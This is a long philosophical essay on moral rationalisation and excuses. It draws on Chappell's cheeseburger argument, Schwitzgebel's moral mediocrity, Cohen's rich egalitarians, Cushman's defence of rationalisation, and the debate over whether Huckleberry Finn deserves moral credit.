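The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose Diane can bring herself to make ten units of extra moral effort this year. Going vegan would take all ten and spare 30 animals. With the same effort, she could instead give an extra $300 to a charity that spares one animal for every $2. Giving up only chicken would take one unit and spare 25 of the 30 animals, since a chicken provides far less meat than a cow.

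| What Diane does | Animals spared in a year |
|---|---|
| Goes vegan | 30 |
| Keeps her diet and gives an extra $300 | 150 |
| Gives up chicken and gives an extra $270 | 160 |
| Keeps her diet and gives nothing extra | 0 |

On these figures, giving does five times as much good as going vegan. The result depends heavily on the charity's effectiveness. If sparing an animal cost the charity $10, the two would do equal good, and if it cost more, going vegan would do more. The result also depends on how much Diane would really give. At $2 an animal, going vegan does more good unless she gives at least $60 more than she otherwise would have. The comparison would be harder if she gave to a malaria charity, because she would have to weigh the suffering of chickens against the life of a child.

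One participant in the 2025 discussion, who had become vegan, said that learning to cook different meals takes effort but that little is needed afterwards. If so, Diane's ten units would spare 30 animals every year, and after five years the diet would match a single year's extra giving. But she could instead set up a monthly payment and leave it running, and then the diet would never catch up.

The example also assumes that Diane has a single supply of effort that she can put into anything. Another participant said that he got tired of things but couldn't cleanly exchange one good action for another. When someone asked Chappell why a vegan diet took so much effort, he said it was mostly changing old habits, plus missing some tastes. He called it "not an unreasonable ask", but said he would much rather just donate more. This candid answer makes the shortage of effort look less severe than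 his essay suggests.

The most practical objection concerns chicken. One of Chappell's readers replied that buying even a single factory-farmed chicken is quite a big deal, and that stopping should probably rank high in impact for effort for someone who does so occasionally. In the example, giving up chicken does more good per unit of effort than giving money, so Diane should do that first and then donate. Chappell can easily accept this. He himself recommends cutting down on chicken and turkey, and thinks that going from a 90% to a 100% ethical diet may do much less good for the same effort. But his argument then defends eating an occasional cheeseburger much better than eating roast chicken every week.

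### Aiming for mediocrity

The bottom row of the table describes someone who agrees with Chappell about effort but makes none. Schwitzgebel (2018), in *Aiming for Moral Mediocrity*, suspects that this is common. He suggests that most people aim to be about as good as the people around them, rather than good by any fixed standard. His cheeseburger ethicist in this paper is Max, who concludes that eating meat is wrong, sees his colleagues in the cafeteria eating it, and joins them. Max now thinks less of nearly everyone, including himself, but he keeps eating meat. Schwitzgebel thinks this tendency to match one's peers would also explain why, in his surveys, ethics professors condemned meat more often than other professors but didn't report eating less of it.

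Some of the evidence comes from Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, where the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested signs meant to discourage visitors from stealing wood. The theft rate was 1.7% where a sign asked people not to take any, and 8% where a sign warned that many past visitors had taken some. Schwitzgebel points out that 92% took no wood even with the second sign, so the study doesn't show that most people follow the crowd. He offers his claim as a conjecture with some support.

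Schwitzgebel thinks that aiming for mediocrity is somewhat bad, though not terrible, and that people use four excuses to avoid admitting even that. Some say they aren't saints, but he replies that one can be less grumpy and more generous without becoming a saint. Others say it is unfair to expect more of them than of everybody else. He answers that some acts are wrong however many people do them, and that a Nazi camp doctor who was kinder than his colleagues was still to blame.

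The other two excuses are more ingenious. In the "happy coincidence" defence, a person concludes that what he wants to do is also best for everyone. Schwitzgebel uses himself as the example, since he travels a lot to give talks and can persuade himself that this makes him a better teacher, citizen and even father, because he comes home with stories for his children. This might be true, but he finds it suspicious that he never has to give anything up. In the "most-you-can-do sweet spot", a person claims that trying any harder would backfire. Schwitzgebel would believe this of a homeless mother of three who has kept her family together through a cold winter, but he doubts it of most people who are comfortably off.

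Chappell avoids the usual form of the happy coincidence defence, because he admits that the animals lose when he buys a burger. But a similar coincidence can arise over whether to try to stop. Someone who likes burgers concludes that buying them is wrong, but that trying to give them up would also be wrong. He then has a moral reason not to try, which is what he wanted anyway. If he adds that he has no effort to spare for anything else, he is also claiming the sweet spot. Chappell doesn't add that, since he says he would rather donate more, which implies that he could.

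So his argument is acceptable if people do put the effort elsewhere, but otherwise it is an excuse. Schwitzgebel's example of a student helps tell the two cases apart. If she says she is aiming for a B+ but doesn't work any harder after getting a C+, she was only hoping for a B+. Similarly, someone who has decided to work on donations instead of diet should be able to point to a larger donation.

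There is some reason to doubt that saved effort usually goes to other good causes. In a 2010 experiment that Schwitzgebel describes, Nina Mazar and Chen-Bo Zhong randomly assigned people to shop in an online store with mostly green products or in one with few. Those who had chosen products from the green store then shared less money with others and were more willing to lie for money. Psychologists call this moral licensing. If it is real and common, a donor may treat his donation as permission to behave worse in other ways. But Schwitzgebel warns that this research shows signs of publication bias, and other studies have found that remembering past good deeds makes people behave better. The evidence is too uncertain to show what Chappell's readers will do with the effort they save.

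A defender of Chappell might add that a standard nobody meets doesn't motivate anyone. *The Economic Perspective On Moral Standards* (2018), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, treats being a "good person" as an incentive, like a sales target. A boss who tells her best salesman to sell a billion vacuum cleaners won't get more work out of him. People may do more good if their friends praise them for giving generously than if their friends demand both generous giving and a perfect diet. That is a reason to be relaxed about Diane's burger if she is giving generously, but it doesn't help Max, who has only noticed what his colleagues eat.

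### Rich egalitarians

In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2000) raised the same problem about money, asking how people who believe in equality can keep high incomes and give little of them away. Cohen had grown up among communists in Montreal, a few of them capitalists. One man, sitting in the plush office building he owned, told him how wonderful it was to see Soviet factories running without capitalists. Cohen included himself in the question, since he earned well and gave away only a fraction of his income.

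In a lecture version, *Political Philosophy and Personal Behavior*, he said he didn't doubt these people's sincerity. He thought it "as easy as pie" to do what one believes is wrong, and counted sincere regret, or sincere criticism of others, as evidence that a person holds a belief he doesn't act on. But he was puzzled that rich egalitarians also thought their conduct fit their principles.

Some rich egalitarians admit that they fall short of their beliefs. Cohen imagines a man who says that he is no saint, but is about as good as most people and fairly generous for someone with his money. He says he at least has the right belief, and asks whether it would be better if he benefited from inequality and also thought that was fine. Cohen accepts this as evidence of sincerity. But it is only an excuse, because it makes the man less open to criticism for not doing what he should have done without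 showing that he didn't have to do it, as a justification would.

Most of the other answers are meant as justifications. One is that a single person's money is too little to make a difference. Cohen replies that the same money can transform several people's lives, and that rich egalitarians do give something, so they can hardly refuse to give more on the ground that more would be negligible. Another justification is that equality is the state's job. Ronald Dworkin's theory of equality supports this answer because it assigns governments the duty to treat everyone with equal concern. Cohen doubts this, since an unequal distribution seems unjust even where no government is responsible for it.

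The philosopher Thomas Nagel offered a justification closer to Chappell's. He thought it reasonable to tax people for the benefit of the poor but unreasonable to expect them to give the same amount voluntarily, partly because giving demands too much of the will. Cohen answered that anyone can give by signing a single standing order at the bank. He distinguished an act's difficulty from its cost. Writing a cheque for $5,000 is slightly easier than writing one for $3,445.66, but it costs more. Cohen thought Nagel had confused the two, since giving away a lot of money is costly but not very difficult.

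The same question arises for Chappell's argument. If willpower is scarce, Diane could sign a standing order, which uses hardly any, and still have most of it left for changing her diet. If the limit is how much she is willing to give up overall, giving up money competes with giving up cheeseburgers, and she should give up whichever does more good. The argument works better on this second reading, but the limit is then her own willingness, which she can't treat as a fact about her that nobody may criticise.

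Cohen took some justifications more seriously. One is that a father who gave away his money while his neighbours kept theirs would have to explain to his daughter why she can't have a bicycle like the boy next door's. Cohen thought this had some substance, though the father could also offer it as an excuse, by saying that he ought to give the money away but can't face her disappointment. A rich egalitarian might instead keep his money in order to run for office or win over influential people. Cohen allowed that this could be a good reason in some political systems, and found it more credible in the United States than in Britain. This justification resembles Chappell's claim about effort, and it too depends on whether the person really uses the money that way.

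Cohen reached no final verdict on rich egalitarians. MacLeod (2012) discussed a version of the problem about rich socialists in *If You're a Libertarian, How Come You're So Rich?* and was more optimistic that they have a satisfactory answer. Chappell combines both kinds of answer, confessing to buying the burger and claiming a justification for not working on the habit.

### When admission becomes the excuse

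*The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2013) contains an earlier version of the story, in which a student meets the professor in the cafeteria. The professor tells the student that Singer's arguments are sound and that it is wrong of her to eat her cheeseburger. She then says that her job is only to discuss arguments, and that it would be unfair to hold an ethicist to higher standards than her colleagues. This is the fairness excuse, and her admission makes it more persuasive because she seems to have nothing to hide. Henry did something similar when he refused to justify keeping slaves but offered "lenity" as the best that Virginians could do.

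Professing a standard may also make it more comfortable to break. *The Socialism of the Rich*, an essay on egalitarianism among academic philosophers, argues that publicly committing to equality lets these philosophers distance themselves from their own privilege. An experiment by Benoît Monin and Dale Miller gives this a little support. Princeton undergraduates who were first given a chance to express egalitarian opinions, or to choose an obviously well-qualified Black or female candidate, were then more willing than others to prefer a white man for a different job. When other researchers repeated the study, the effect was only about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The research also concerned people who had shown good values, not people who had admitted a fault.

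Saying "At least I admit it" doesn't justify eating a burger, but people can use it to justify continuing to eat them. If Diane accepts that justification because she wants to keep eating burgers, she is still rationalising, though about whether she has to change rather than whether eating meat is wrong. Schwitzgebel ends his paper on mediocrity by telling readers to accept the criticism they deserve for their low ambitions or to change those ambitions, and someone could easily accept the criticism to avoid changing. Suppose a student asks Diane why she doesn't at least give up chicken. She might say that she has, or explain what she is doing instead. If she says only that she has already told the class eating meat is wrong, she is using her admission as an excuse.

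## The view that rationalisation has its uses

Butler and Kant thought that rationalising damages a person's judgment, but some psychologists and philosophers think it can also improve it. People often act out of habit, or because everyone around them does the same, and work out their reasons afterwards. On this view, those reasons may still be good, and they can change what the person does next.

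### Learning from one's own behaviour

The psychologist Fiery Cushman (2020) argues for this view in *Rationalization is rational*. He uses "rationalisation" more broadly than Schwitzgebel and Ellis do, to mean making up beliefs and desires that would have made a past action sensible, and then adopting them. In a classic experiment, people chose between two things they valued about equally, such as a toaster and a radio. Afterwards they placed a higher value on the one they had chosen and a lower value on the other. This seems to reverse the usual order, in which people choose a toaster because they already like it.

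Rationalisation would be harmful if people acted only from reasoning or by mistake. Cushman imagines someone who wants cookies, believes they are in the kitchen and goes to the living room. If she then decides that the cookies must be in the living room, she has wasted a trip and now also holds a false belief. But people also act from instinct, habit and social norms, without weighing up beliefs and desires. Natural selection shaped their instincts, past rewards shaped their habits, and cultural evolution shaped their norms, so the behaviour these produce tends to be good for them. This behaviour therefore contains information that they may not have in any other form.

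One of Cushman's examples comes from Fiji, where custom forbids women to eat certain kinds of seafood while they are pregnant or breastfeeding. Most of these foods are toxic and especially dangerous to fetuses and infants, but he says most women avoid them only because it is the custom. Suppose a woman refuses some of this seafood and then wonders why she did. Her refusal would make sense if the food were dangerous, so she comes to believe that it is. Although that isn't why she refused, her belief about the food is true, and she can use it to work out, for example, that she shouldn't feed it to her baby or to anyone who is ill. Cushman calls this kind of explanation a "useful fiction".

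People also need some way to avoid silly explanations. Someone who recoils from a snake could explain it by deciding that snakes shoot crossbows. Cushman suggests that people roughly follow Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

*P(d, b | a) ∝ P(a | d, b) × P(d, b)*

Here *a* is the action, and *d* and *b* are the desires and beliefs that might explain it. The probability of an explanation, given the action, is proportional to how probable the explanation was beforehand, multiplied by how likely the action would be if the explanation were true. Crossbows would explain the recoil well, but they were far too improbable beforehand. In the Fijian case, to use invented numbers, suppose the woman first gives the food a 10% chance of being dangerous, and thinks she would refuse dangerous food 90% of the time and safe food 10% of the time. Her refusal then raises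 her estimate of the danger to 50%.

The formula doesn't help Dana, who kept the newspaper seller's nineteen dollars. By far the most likely explanation of her behaviour is that she wanted the money, and she already knew that. To reach her excuse about the wet newspapers, she has to ignore that explanation because she dislikes it.

Several researchers who replied to Cushman in the same journal doubted his evidence. Dahl and Waltzer pointed out that when researchers interviewed the Fijian mothers, most said that the foods could harm their babies, so they seem to have had a reason all along. But a mother who had rationalised the custom would give the same answer, so the interviews can't show whether the belief or the avoidance came first. Stafford objected that the effects in experiments are small. In one study that Cushman relies on, tricking people into thinking they had chosen one holiday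 destination over another moved their ratings by about 0.07 points on a six-point scale. Saxe and Nettle noted that if Cushman is right, people who rationalise more should go on to make better plans, and that he offers surprisingly little evidence of such benefits. His theory plausibly explains what rationalising could be for, but nobody has yet shown that rationalising does people much good.

### Useful to whom

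Cushman claims only that rationalisation is useful for survival and reproduction. He leaves it to philosophers to decide whether that is the kind of improvement they want.

A custom can last because it benefits the people who enforce it. Suppose a planter's son, brought up to think slavery natural, wonders why his family keeps slaves. The practice would make sense if the slaves were better off enslaved, so he comes to believe that they are. He has reasoned as the Fijian woman did. But her custom protects her and her child, while his benefits his family at the expense of the people they enslave, and the belief he gets from it is false.

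Graham makes a similar point about whole groups. Shared beliefs that justify a group's past can make its members loyal and orderly even if the beliefs are untrue. His example is manifest destiny, the doctrine that white Americans were meant to spread across the continent. Critics have described it as a rationalisation of slavery and the genocide of Native Americans. Calhoun's claim that slavery was a positive good was useful to slaveholders in the same way.

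Quilty-Dunn thinks that much rationalisation protects people's good opinion of themselves, which keeps them motivated and wards off depression. In one experiment, people who had just eaten beef jerky were less inclined than people who had eaten cashews to think that cows have emotions. Eating jerky gave them no information about cows, and the change of belief may have made them more comfortable without benefiting cows.

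In their reply to Cushman, Ellis and Schwitzgebel say he describes only one form of rationalisation, and not the most typical. Dana makes her excuses before she walks off with the money, and she might have given it back if she hadn't thought of any. Her excuses helped her to do wrong, whereas the Fijian woman had already refused the food when she asked herself why. Brody and Costa list studies that found rationalisation among shoplifters, a contract killer and perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide. These studies don't show that the excuses led to the crimes, since people who have done terrible things have more to excuse.

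Cushman and the critics of rationalisation are mostly talking about different things. He defends the general practice of making up reasons after the fact, which is often harmless and may be helpful. The critics object morally to reasoning that protects a benefit at someone else's expense. The Fijian woman isn't doing that, so showing that she gains from her reasoning doesn't excuse Dana.

### Four costs of rationalising

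Schwitzgebel and Ellis accept that rationalisation has some benefits. An academic field may need stubborn people who defend unpopular ideas whatever the evidence, and a good argument is still good even if someone found it for a bad reason. But they argue that rationalising harms people's thinking more than it helps.

One risk of rationalisation is overconfidence, because someone who looks for evidence in a biased way usually ends up surer of a conclusion than they should be. This can be dangerous even when the conclusion is right, for example if a juror who has grounds only for suspicion becomes certain enough to convict.

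Rationalising also makes it harder for other people to correct a mistake. A friend can normally challenge a belief by showing that it is false or that the reasons for it are bad. Someone who doesn't know whether the stock market will rise tomorrow can still point out that hearing it from a man on television is a poor reason to think so. But if a friend proves to Dana that last week's newspapers were dry, she will look for another excuse, because the newspapers were never why she thought she could keep the money.

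The same thing happens when she questions herself. She can examine her stated reasons carefully, and even reject one of them, without noticing that she wanted the money.

The fourth cost falls on the people Dana talks to. In a January 2016 blog post, Schwitzgebel and Ellis explain that if a reason convinces a sensible person, that is some evidence that it is a good reason. A listener who takes Dana's excuses for her real reasons will therefore give them more weight than they deserve. In their longer paper, they describe the fourth cost differently. People notice rationalising in others more than in themselves, so each side of an argument comes to distrust the other, and the distrust reinforces itself.

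### Whether intelligence and expertise help

Intelligence may not help people see through their own excuses. Schwitzgebel and Ellis cite a review by the psychologists Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak, which found that people's bias towards their own side has little to do with their intelligence. Knowledge can make the problem worse by giving people more material for excuses, as an ethicist who wants to steal a library book could probably find a justification in half a dozen moral theories.

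In two studies, in 2012 and 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested professional philosophers for order effects, in which people's verdict on a case depends on which other case they read first. Philosophers and non-philosophers judged a series of moral dilemmas and then said whether they accepted certain general principles. The order affected the philosophers' verdicts just as much as other people's. The philosophers were also at least as likely to endorse principles that made those verdicts look reasonable.

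Some participants in the 2015 study considered themselves experts on the problems they were judging, such as the "trolley problems" about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. According to Schwitzgebel, more than 90% of these experts had PhDs in philosophy. They showed the same effects as everyone else, even when the researchers urged them to slow down and reflect.

The order in which someone reads two dilemmas is no reason to accept a moral principle, so these studies are good evidence that philosophers fit principles to verdicts they have already reached. But the participants had nothing to gain from either verdict, so the results show less about self-serving excuses like Dana's.

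Another study, by Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, is closer to Dana's case. If ethicists were especially good at either living by their principles or bending them to suit their behaviour, their principles and behaviour should match better than those of other professors. Schwitzgebel and Ellis report that the match was about equally loose in every group, which suggests that expertise in ethics neither prevents rationalisation nor makes it much worse.

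Watching oneself for bias doesn't seem to help much either. Rationalisation is largely unconscious, so a person may look for bias, find none and become even more confident. Butler's advice to presume oneself guilty of self-deceit avoids this problem, because it doesn't depend on finding bias. Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest that researchers state openly which conclusions they would hate to reach, and that they co-write with opponents they respect.

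### A critic's reply

*Rationalization* (2016), a reply on another blog, argues that all four objections to rationalisation are weak. People often can't tell whether someone is rationalising, even when it is themselves, and the critic doubts that hidden differences in motive could ruin a discussion. If an opponent's argument collapses and he looks for a new one, the other side can refute that too, or else the discussion has gained a better argument. An excuse can also become a person's real reason over time.

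The critic adds that bias causes overconfidence, and that reasoning after the fact need not be more biased than other reasoning. This is true, but Schwitzgebel and Ellis could agree, because they count reasoning as rationalisation only if it is biased.

The point about discussion is stronger, at least for a philosophy seminar, where nobody suffers while the argument goes on. The newspaper seller, however, stays nineteen dollars short for as long as Dana keeps finding new excuses. Senators could have refuted Calhoun's claims one at a time, but enslaved people would have suffered in the meantime.

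This fits the critic's suspicion that people object to rationalisation because it is sometimes morally bad, and then look for intellectual faults to strengthen their case, which would itself be a rationalisation. The suspicion is unfair to Schwitzgebel and Ellis, who set out to ask about the quality of people's thinking. But the critic is right that the moral objection doesn't depend on the four harms they describe. Even if Dana's excuses harmed no one's thinking, they would still be helping her to keep another person's money.

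### Excuses as pretence

Butler thought that self-deceivers are never completely sincere. The philosopher Jason D'Cruz (2015), in *Rationalization as performative pretense*, also doubts that people fully believe their excuses, though for a different reason. Most philosophers hold that nobody can consciously decide what to believe on grounds that they don't think bear on its truth. Yet people who make excuses often seem to do this. For example, a man says he understated his income this year because he paid too much tax last year, though he knows that this doesn't settle whether he may understate it. D'Cruz's solution is that the man is pretending to weigh reasons, much as an actor might.

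A reader of Schwitzgebel and Ellis's blog post pointed out that rationalisations often fool nobody. If a man says it was fine to hit someone because "he was being a pain in the ass", his listeners know he is making an excuse, and he probably knows it too.

People who only act as if they believe their rationalisations may stop when they have something to lose. In a reply to Cushman, D'Cruz describes a scientist who tells herself that her colleagues criticise her work because they can't understand her original ideas. She may start to listen when her tenure decision approaches. But D'Cruz accepts that some people come to believe their own stories, and this scientist might hold on to hers even as it ruins her career.

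If Dana is only pretending, she is closer to the Dana who admits that she is stealing, and she can't use confusion as an excuse. One way to find out whether she is pretending would be to raise the stakes. If she would lose her job for keeping money that wasn't hers, she might stop talking about wet newspapers.

### When an excuse binds the person who makes it

An invented reason can also affect what a person does later. Jesse Summers (2017), in *Post hoc ergo propter hoc*, argues that rationalising puts people under practical pressure to be consistent, and so helps them work out which reasons are good. In a summary of the paper, Summers (2016) gives the example of someone who says they bought a book in order to write notes in it. That person treats this as a good reason, even if not a sufficient one, to buy books in general. Few people would consider "because it's purple" a good reason to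 buy books in general.

Summers also describes someone who stops eating meat because a best friend has stopped, but who claims to have done so for ethical reasons. By repeating those reasons, the person may come to recognise how strong they are and eventually act on them. Summers accepts that the drawbacks of rationalising may still outweigh benefits like this one.

Altay and Mercier describe a social version of the same pressure. In their view, an excuse works because the speaker is telling other people that she shares their values, acted on them and will keep doing so. If she then behaves differently, she loses credibility. They cite experiments in which people rationalised less when their actions were private. If they are right, Dana will feel more bound by an excuse she gives to a friend than by one she thinks of on the way home.

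Whether this pressure improves people's conduct depends on what their excuses require of them. The new vegetarian's invented reason requires more than the real one, because it still applies if the friend goes back to eating meat, whereas Dana's excuses require less than the standard she already had. Schwitzgebel and Ellis imagine her later watching a man called Julio keep extra change that a café worker gave him by mistake. She remembers deciding that she could keep hers, sees no relevant difference and concludes that Julio can keep his. This time she is being consistent, as Summers would expect, rather than rationalising. But in doing so she has turned her exception into a rule, and she will think it applies the next time a cashier makes a mistake.

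Henry's talk of lenity was the more demanding kind of excuse, and Pleasants could have quoted it back to him when Henry gave Pedro away. Even Calhoun's boast about the kind care of old and sick slaves gave critics a standard to hold planters to, although it did not challenge slavery itself.

However, an excuse doesn't commit people to anything if they can swap it for another. Dana had thought of three by the time she walked away from the newsstand, so if a friend holds her to one, she can switch to either of the others.

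## Whether openness to reasons matters more than acting from the right reasons

Dana can swap one excuse for another because reasons didn't settle the matter for her. Perhaps, then, the important thing about a person is openness to reasons, a readiness to change one's views and conduct when somebody offers good grounds. Others think it matters more whether the person already acts for the reasons that make an act right, such as the newspaper seller's loss.

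Most people are open to reasons and act from the right reasons to some degree, but a person can do one without the other. A landlord who feels nothing for his tenants might still follow a sound argument about how to treat them, even at his own expense. A grandmother who has never reconsidered an opinion might give her last meal to a hungry stranger. The dispute is over which of them is morally better, and which deserves more credit when both do the right thing.

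### Seeing a reason and acting on it

Responding to reasons takes both receptivity, the ability to recognise them, and reactivity, the ability to act on the ones recognised. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, Fischer and Ravizza use this distinction to explain when people are responsible for what they do at all. They hold that the act must come from a decision process that is the person's own and that responds to reasons.

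It is hard to say how responsive the process has to be. If it had to respond to every good reason, nobody would be responsible for a weak-willed act. But a standard that required a response in only one imaginable situation would be too lenient. It would count a shoplifter as responsive if he would put the goods back only when the shop assistant wore a green hat, which he regards as an excellent reason not to steal, though he hardly seems to understand reasons. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* explains that Fischer and Ravizza call this the problem of strange patterns. They solve it by setting a higher standard for receptivity than for reactivity, so a responsible person must recognise reasons in a reasonably sensible pattern but needs only a weak ability to act on them.

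Both Danas probably meet this standard. The one who admits that she is stealing sees the reason to return the nineteen dollars, and would act on it if a policeman were watching. The one who rationalises would see the same reason at once if a stranger had pocketed the money. So the standard doesn't rank them, but it helps show what went wrong in each. The candid Dana's receptivity works but her reactivity fails. The other Dana's wish for the money distorts her view of the reason, but her reactivity may work well enough, since she might have given the money back if she hadn't thought of an excuse.

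The policeman example may show less than it seems to. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) argues from the case of psychopaths that the ability to recognise reasons and the ability to react to them each divide into parts. If so, someone might react to the threat of arrest and still be unable to react to another person's loss.

*Moral Worth* (2002), by Nomy Arpaly, describes both failures in more ordinary people. A mother who runs her grown son's life can't grasp what is wrong with paternalism, however often people explain it. Mary knows that she promised to return a friend's book, but it is freezing outside, so she stays at home and feels guilty. The mother doesn't see the moral reason against what she does, while Mary sees the reason to go but doesn't care enough to act on it. Arpaly warns that the two failures are hard to tell apart. People often wonder whether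 a spouse doesn't see the dust or doesn't care about it, and it may be both, because people notice less of what matters less to them. Dana, too, might see the seller's side more clearly if she cared more about him.

A rough test of openness has two parts: whether a better argument would change a person's view, and whether the new view would change what they do. Diane, who teaches that eating meat is wrong and then goes out for a cheeseburger, passes the first part but fails the second. She has already accepted the argument, so another one won't help, which was Aristotle's puzzle about the man who chokes on water. The Dana who rationalises fails the first part.

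Openness to reasons means being moved by better arguments, not just more persuasive ones. Someone who gives in to every fluent speaker is easily led, so a test of his openness should include whether he resists bad arguments. It should also include arguments he would rather not hear. Cyrus, the lapsed vegetarian, readily accepted the argument that his own lunch made no difference, but this is weak evidence of openness because the argument excused his lapse.

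### Huckleberry Finn, Himmler and Edwards

Much of the philosophical debate is about Huckleberry Finn, who does the right thing and thinks it is wrong. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) took the case from Mark Twain's novel. Huck, who grew up in slaveholding Missouri, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from his owner, Miss Watson. As they near the place where Jim will be legally free, Huck's conscience begins to torment him because he thinks he is helping to rob a woman who never harmed him. Jim says that he will buy his wife and children out of slavery, or steal the children if he can't buy them, and Huck is horrified. He decides to paddle ashore and report Jim, and at once he feels "light as a feather".

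As Huck sets off in the canoe, Jim calls after him that he is the best friend Jim ever had, and the only one he has now. Huck feels sick but keeps paddling. Then he meets two slave hunters, who ask whether his companion is white or black. He tries to tell them the truth, but can't get the words out, and says that the man is white. He blames this on weakness, saying he "hadn't the spunk of a rabbit".

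Bennett describes this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. He uses "sympathy" to mean any fellow-feeling, such as pity or a reluctance to cause harm. It isn't a judgment about what one ought to do, and it can lead people astray, as when a mother can't bear to hand her sick, screaming child to the doctor. Bennett points out that all of Huck's reasons favor turning Jim in, and that he has only a feeling against it, which he never treats as an argument.

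Bennett uses Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, as an example of someone whose bad morality overrode his sympathy. In a speech to SS generals, Himmler praised them for having remained "decent fellows" while hundreds of corpses lay in front of them. He told his doctor that destroying the Jews would be a great burden for him. Bennett concludes that Himmler felt for his victims but overrode the feeling on principle, and that doing so caused his nausea and stomach convulsions.

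Bennett was probably wrong to think that Himmler had to suppress pity for his victims. Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, quotes an earlier part of the speech Bennett discusses, in which Himmler said that the SS owed decency "to those of our own blood and to no one else". Himmler did have stomach pains, but he was already discussing them with his fiancée in 1928, long before he murdered anyone, and he blamed them on the strain of always being good. Holton finds no evidence that Himmler ever sympathised with the people he persecuted. Other people must have suppressed their pity in order to do something cruel, and Bennett suspects that some of the churchmen who had heretics tortured did so.

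That makes him more like Bennett's third example, the eighteenth-century New England theologian Jonathan Edwards, who believed that sinners deserve to suffer in hell for ever. Edwards argued that a punishment should be exactly as bad as the crime. God is infinitely excellent, so any crime against him is infinitely bad and deserves infinite punishment. Edwards also held that the saints in heaven will rejoice when they see the damned in torment, and will not pity them, because they will know that pity isn't fitting. Bennett calls this morality worse than Himmler's, though Edwards tormented nobody. Bennett suspects that ordinary sympathy played little part in Edwards's life, since Edwards thought people could adjust their pity to suit an authority.

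Back on the raft, Huck gives up on morality. He reckons he would have felt just as bad if he had turned Jim in, so from now on he will do "whichever come handiest at the time". Bennett thinks this is a mistake even for someone as kind as Huck. Kind people have spells of anger, meanness or depression, and principles help them behave well until the spell passes. It never occurs to Huck that he could revise his principles instead of abandoning them.

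Bennett's example of someone who did is the poet Wilfred Owen, who entered the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier and came close to pacifism. In "Dulce et Decorum Est", Owen describes a man choking to death in a gas attack. He says that anyone who had seen it would stop repeating the old lie that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country.

Bennett thinks the lesson for everyone is to keep their morality open to revision and let their sympathies influence it. People can be fairly sure that some of their principles are bad without knowing which, even though they can't sensibly say of any particular principle they hold that it is a bad one, just as they can't say "I believe this, but it's false". He doesn't give sympathy a "blank cheque", since he thinks the Allies were right to fight the Second World War and that its horrors shouldn't have turned their soldiers into pacifists.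 But he gives no rule for deciding when sympathy should win, which is a gap because Edwards could have said that he too was keeping his feelings in their proper place.

### Whether Huck deserves credit

Bennett holds that Huck does the right thing because he is soft-hearted, and that it is partly luck that this leads him to act rightly. Arpaly, who writes about moral worth, the credit a person deserves for a right act, thinks Huck may deserve much more credit than that. Kant gives the example of a grocer who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business. The grocer does the right thing, but for a reason that has nothing to do with why it is right.

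Wanting to do right isn't enough to earn credit either. Arpaly imagines Ron, an extremist who believes that killing Jews is wrong but that killing people in general isn't. He very much wants to kill Tamara, but he doesn't because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. He gets no credit, since her being Jewish isn't what makes killing her wrong. According to Arpaly, people deserve credit for a right act when they do it for the reasons that make it right, and they deserve more credit the more deeply they care about those reasons. They don't need to know that these are moral reasons.

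Arpaly reads Huck as someone who has gradually learned, without thinking it through, that Jim is a person like himself. They share a language and most of their knowledge, ignorance and superstitions. At one point Huck finds himself apologising to Jim, which the people he grew up among would have found unthinkable. He can't bring himself to betray Jim largely because he now sees him as a person, and Jim's being a person is what makes the betrayal wrong. Arpaly calls doing the right thing against one's own judgment inverse akrasia. She thinks milder cases are common, such as a student who waves a copy of Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, preaches selfishness, and loses sleep helping his friends.

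A passing moment of kindness deserves very little moral credit on this account. Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, complained in his diaries of attacks of "weakness of will", in which he felt compassion for the regime's victims. Arpaly imagines that one evening he is too tired to resist his compassion and lets a Jewish acquaintance leave the country. Even if he acts for the same reason as Huck, his compassion is shallow, because he usually overcomes it easily.

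Holton agrees that people often do right against their own judgment, but he doubts that many do so for the right moral reason with no idea that they are. He calls that "moral blindsight", after the condition in which people can avoid obstacles without being aware of seeing them. He also doubts that Twain's Huck has it. When Twain read the canoe scene aloud on a tour in 1895, he wrote an introduction saying that "a sound heart is a safer guide than an ill-trained conscience", and gave Huck a new line: "I couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong." In a version from 1896, Huck complains that his conscience would have kept him awake for a week either way. Holton concludes that Huck isn't acting against his judgment, because he no longer has one. His feeling for Jim already strikes him as a moral claim, and competes with what he learned at home.

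Twain wrote these lines more than ten years after the novel came out, and in the novel Huck says that he "knowed very well" he had done wrong. Holton has to take this to mean wrong according to his conscience. Arpaly says that her argument doesn't depend on what Twain meant, and an invented Huck is enough to show what would deserve credit. Holton's better point is that Arpaly's other examples fail too. Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder had suggested that Oskar Schindler, who saved many of his Jewish workers from the Nazis, at first thought of himself as a cynical businessman with lapses. Holton examines the history behind the film and finds that Schindler knew why he was helping.

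Holton thinks moral blindsight is possible. The philosopher Zoë Johnson King has argued that people who have no idea they are doing a certain kind of thing do it by accident and deserve no credit. Holton replies that cyclists turn a corner by first steering briefly the other way, and that most do this without knowing it, though not by accident. Still, a cyclist doesn't notice the movement, whereas Huck notices that he is protecting Jim and frets about it. People in Huck's position usually want to think well of themselves, so they have a strong motive to find the good reason they are acting on.

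If Holton is right, the two sides of the main dispute are closer than they look. He thinks sympathy pushes people towards moral beliefs much as seeing something pushes them to believe it is there. When people catch themselves doing what they used to think wrong, they can change their conduct or their judgment. Many who take part in atrocities change their judgment, and so does Dana. But if Huck had changed his judgment to fit his conduct, he would have discovered that slavery was wrong. The change would have been an improvement because sympathy, not greed, had altered his conduct.

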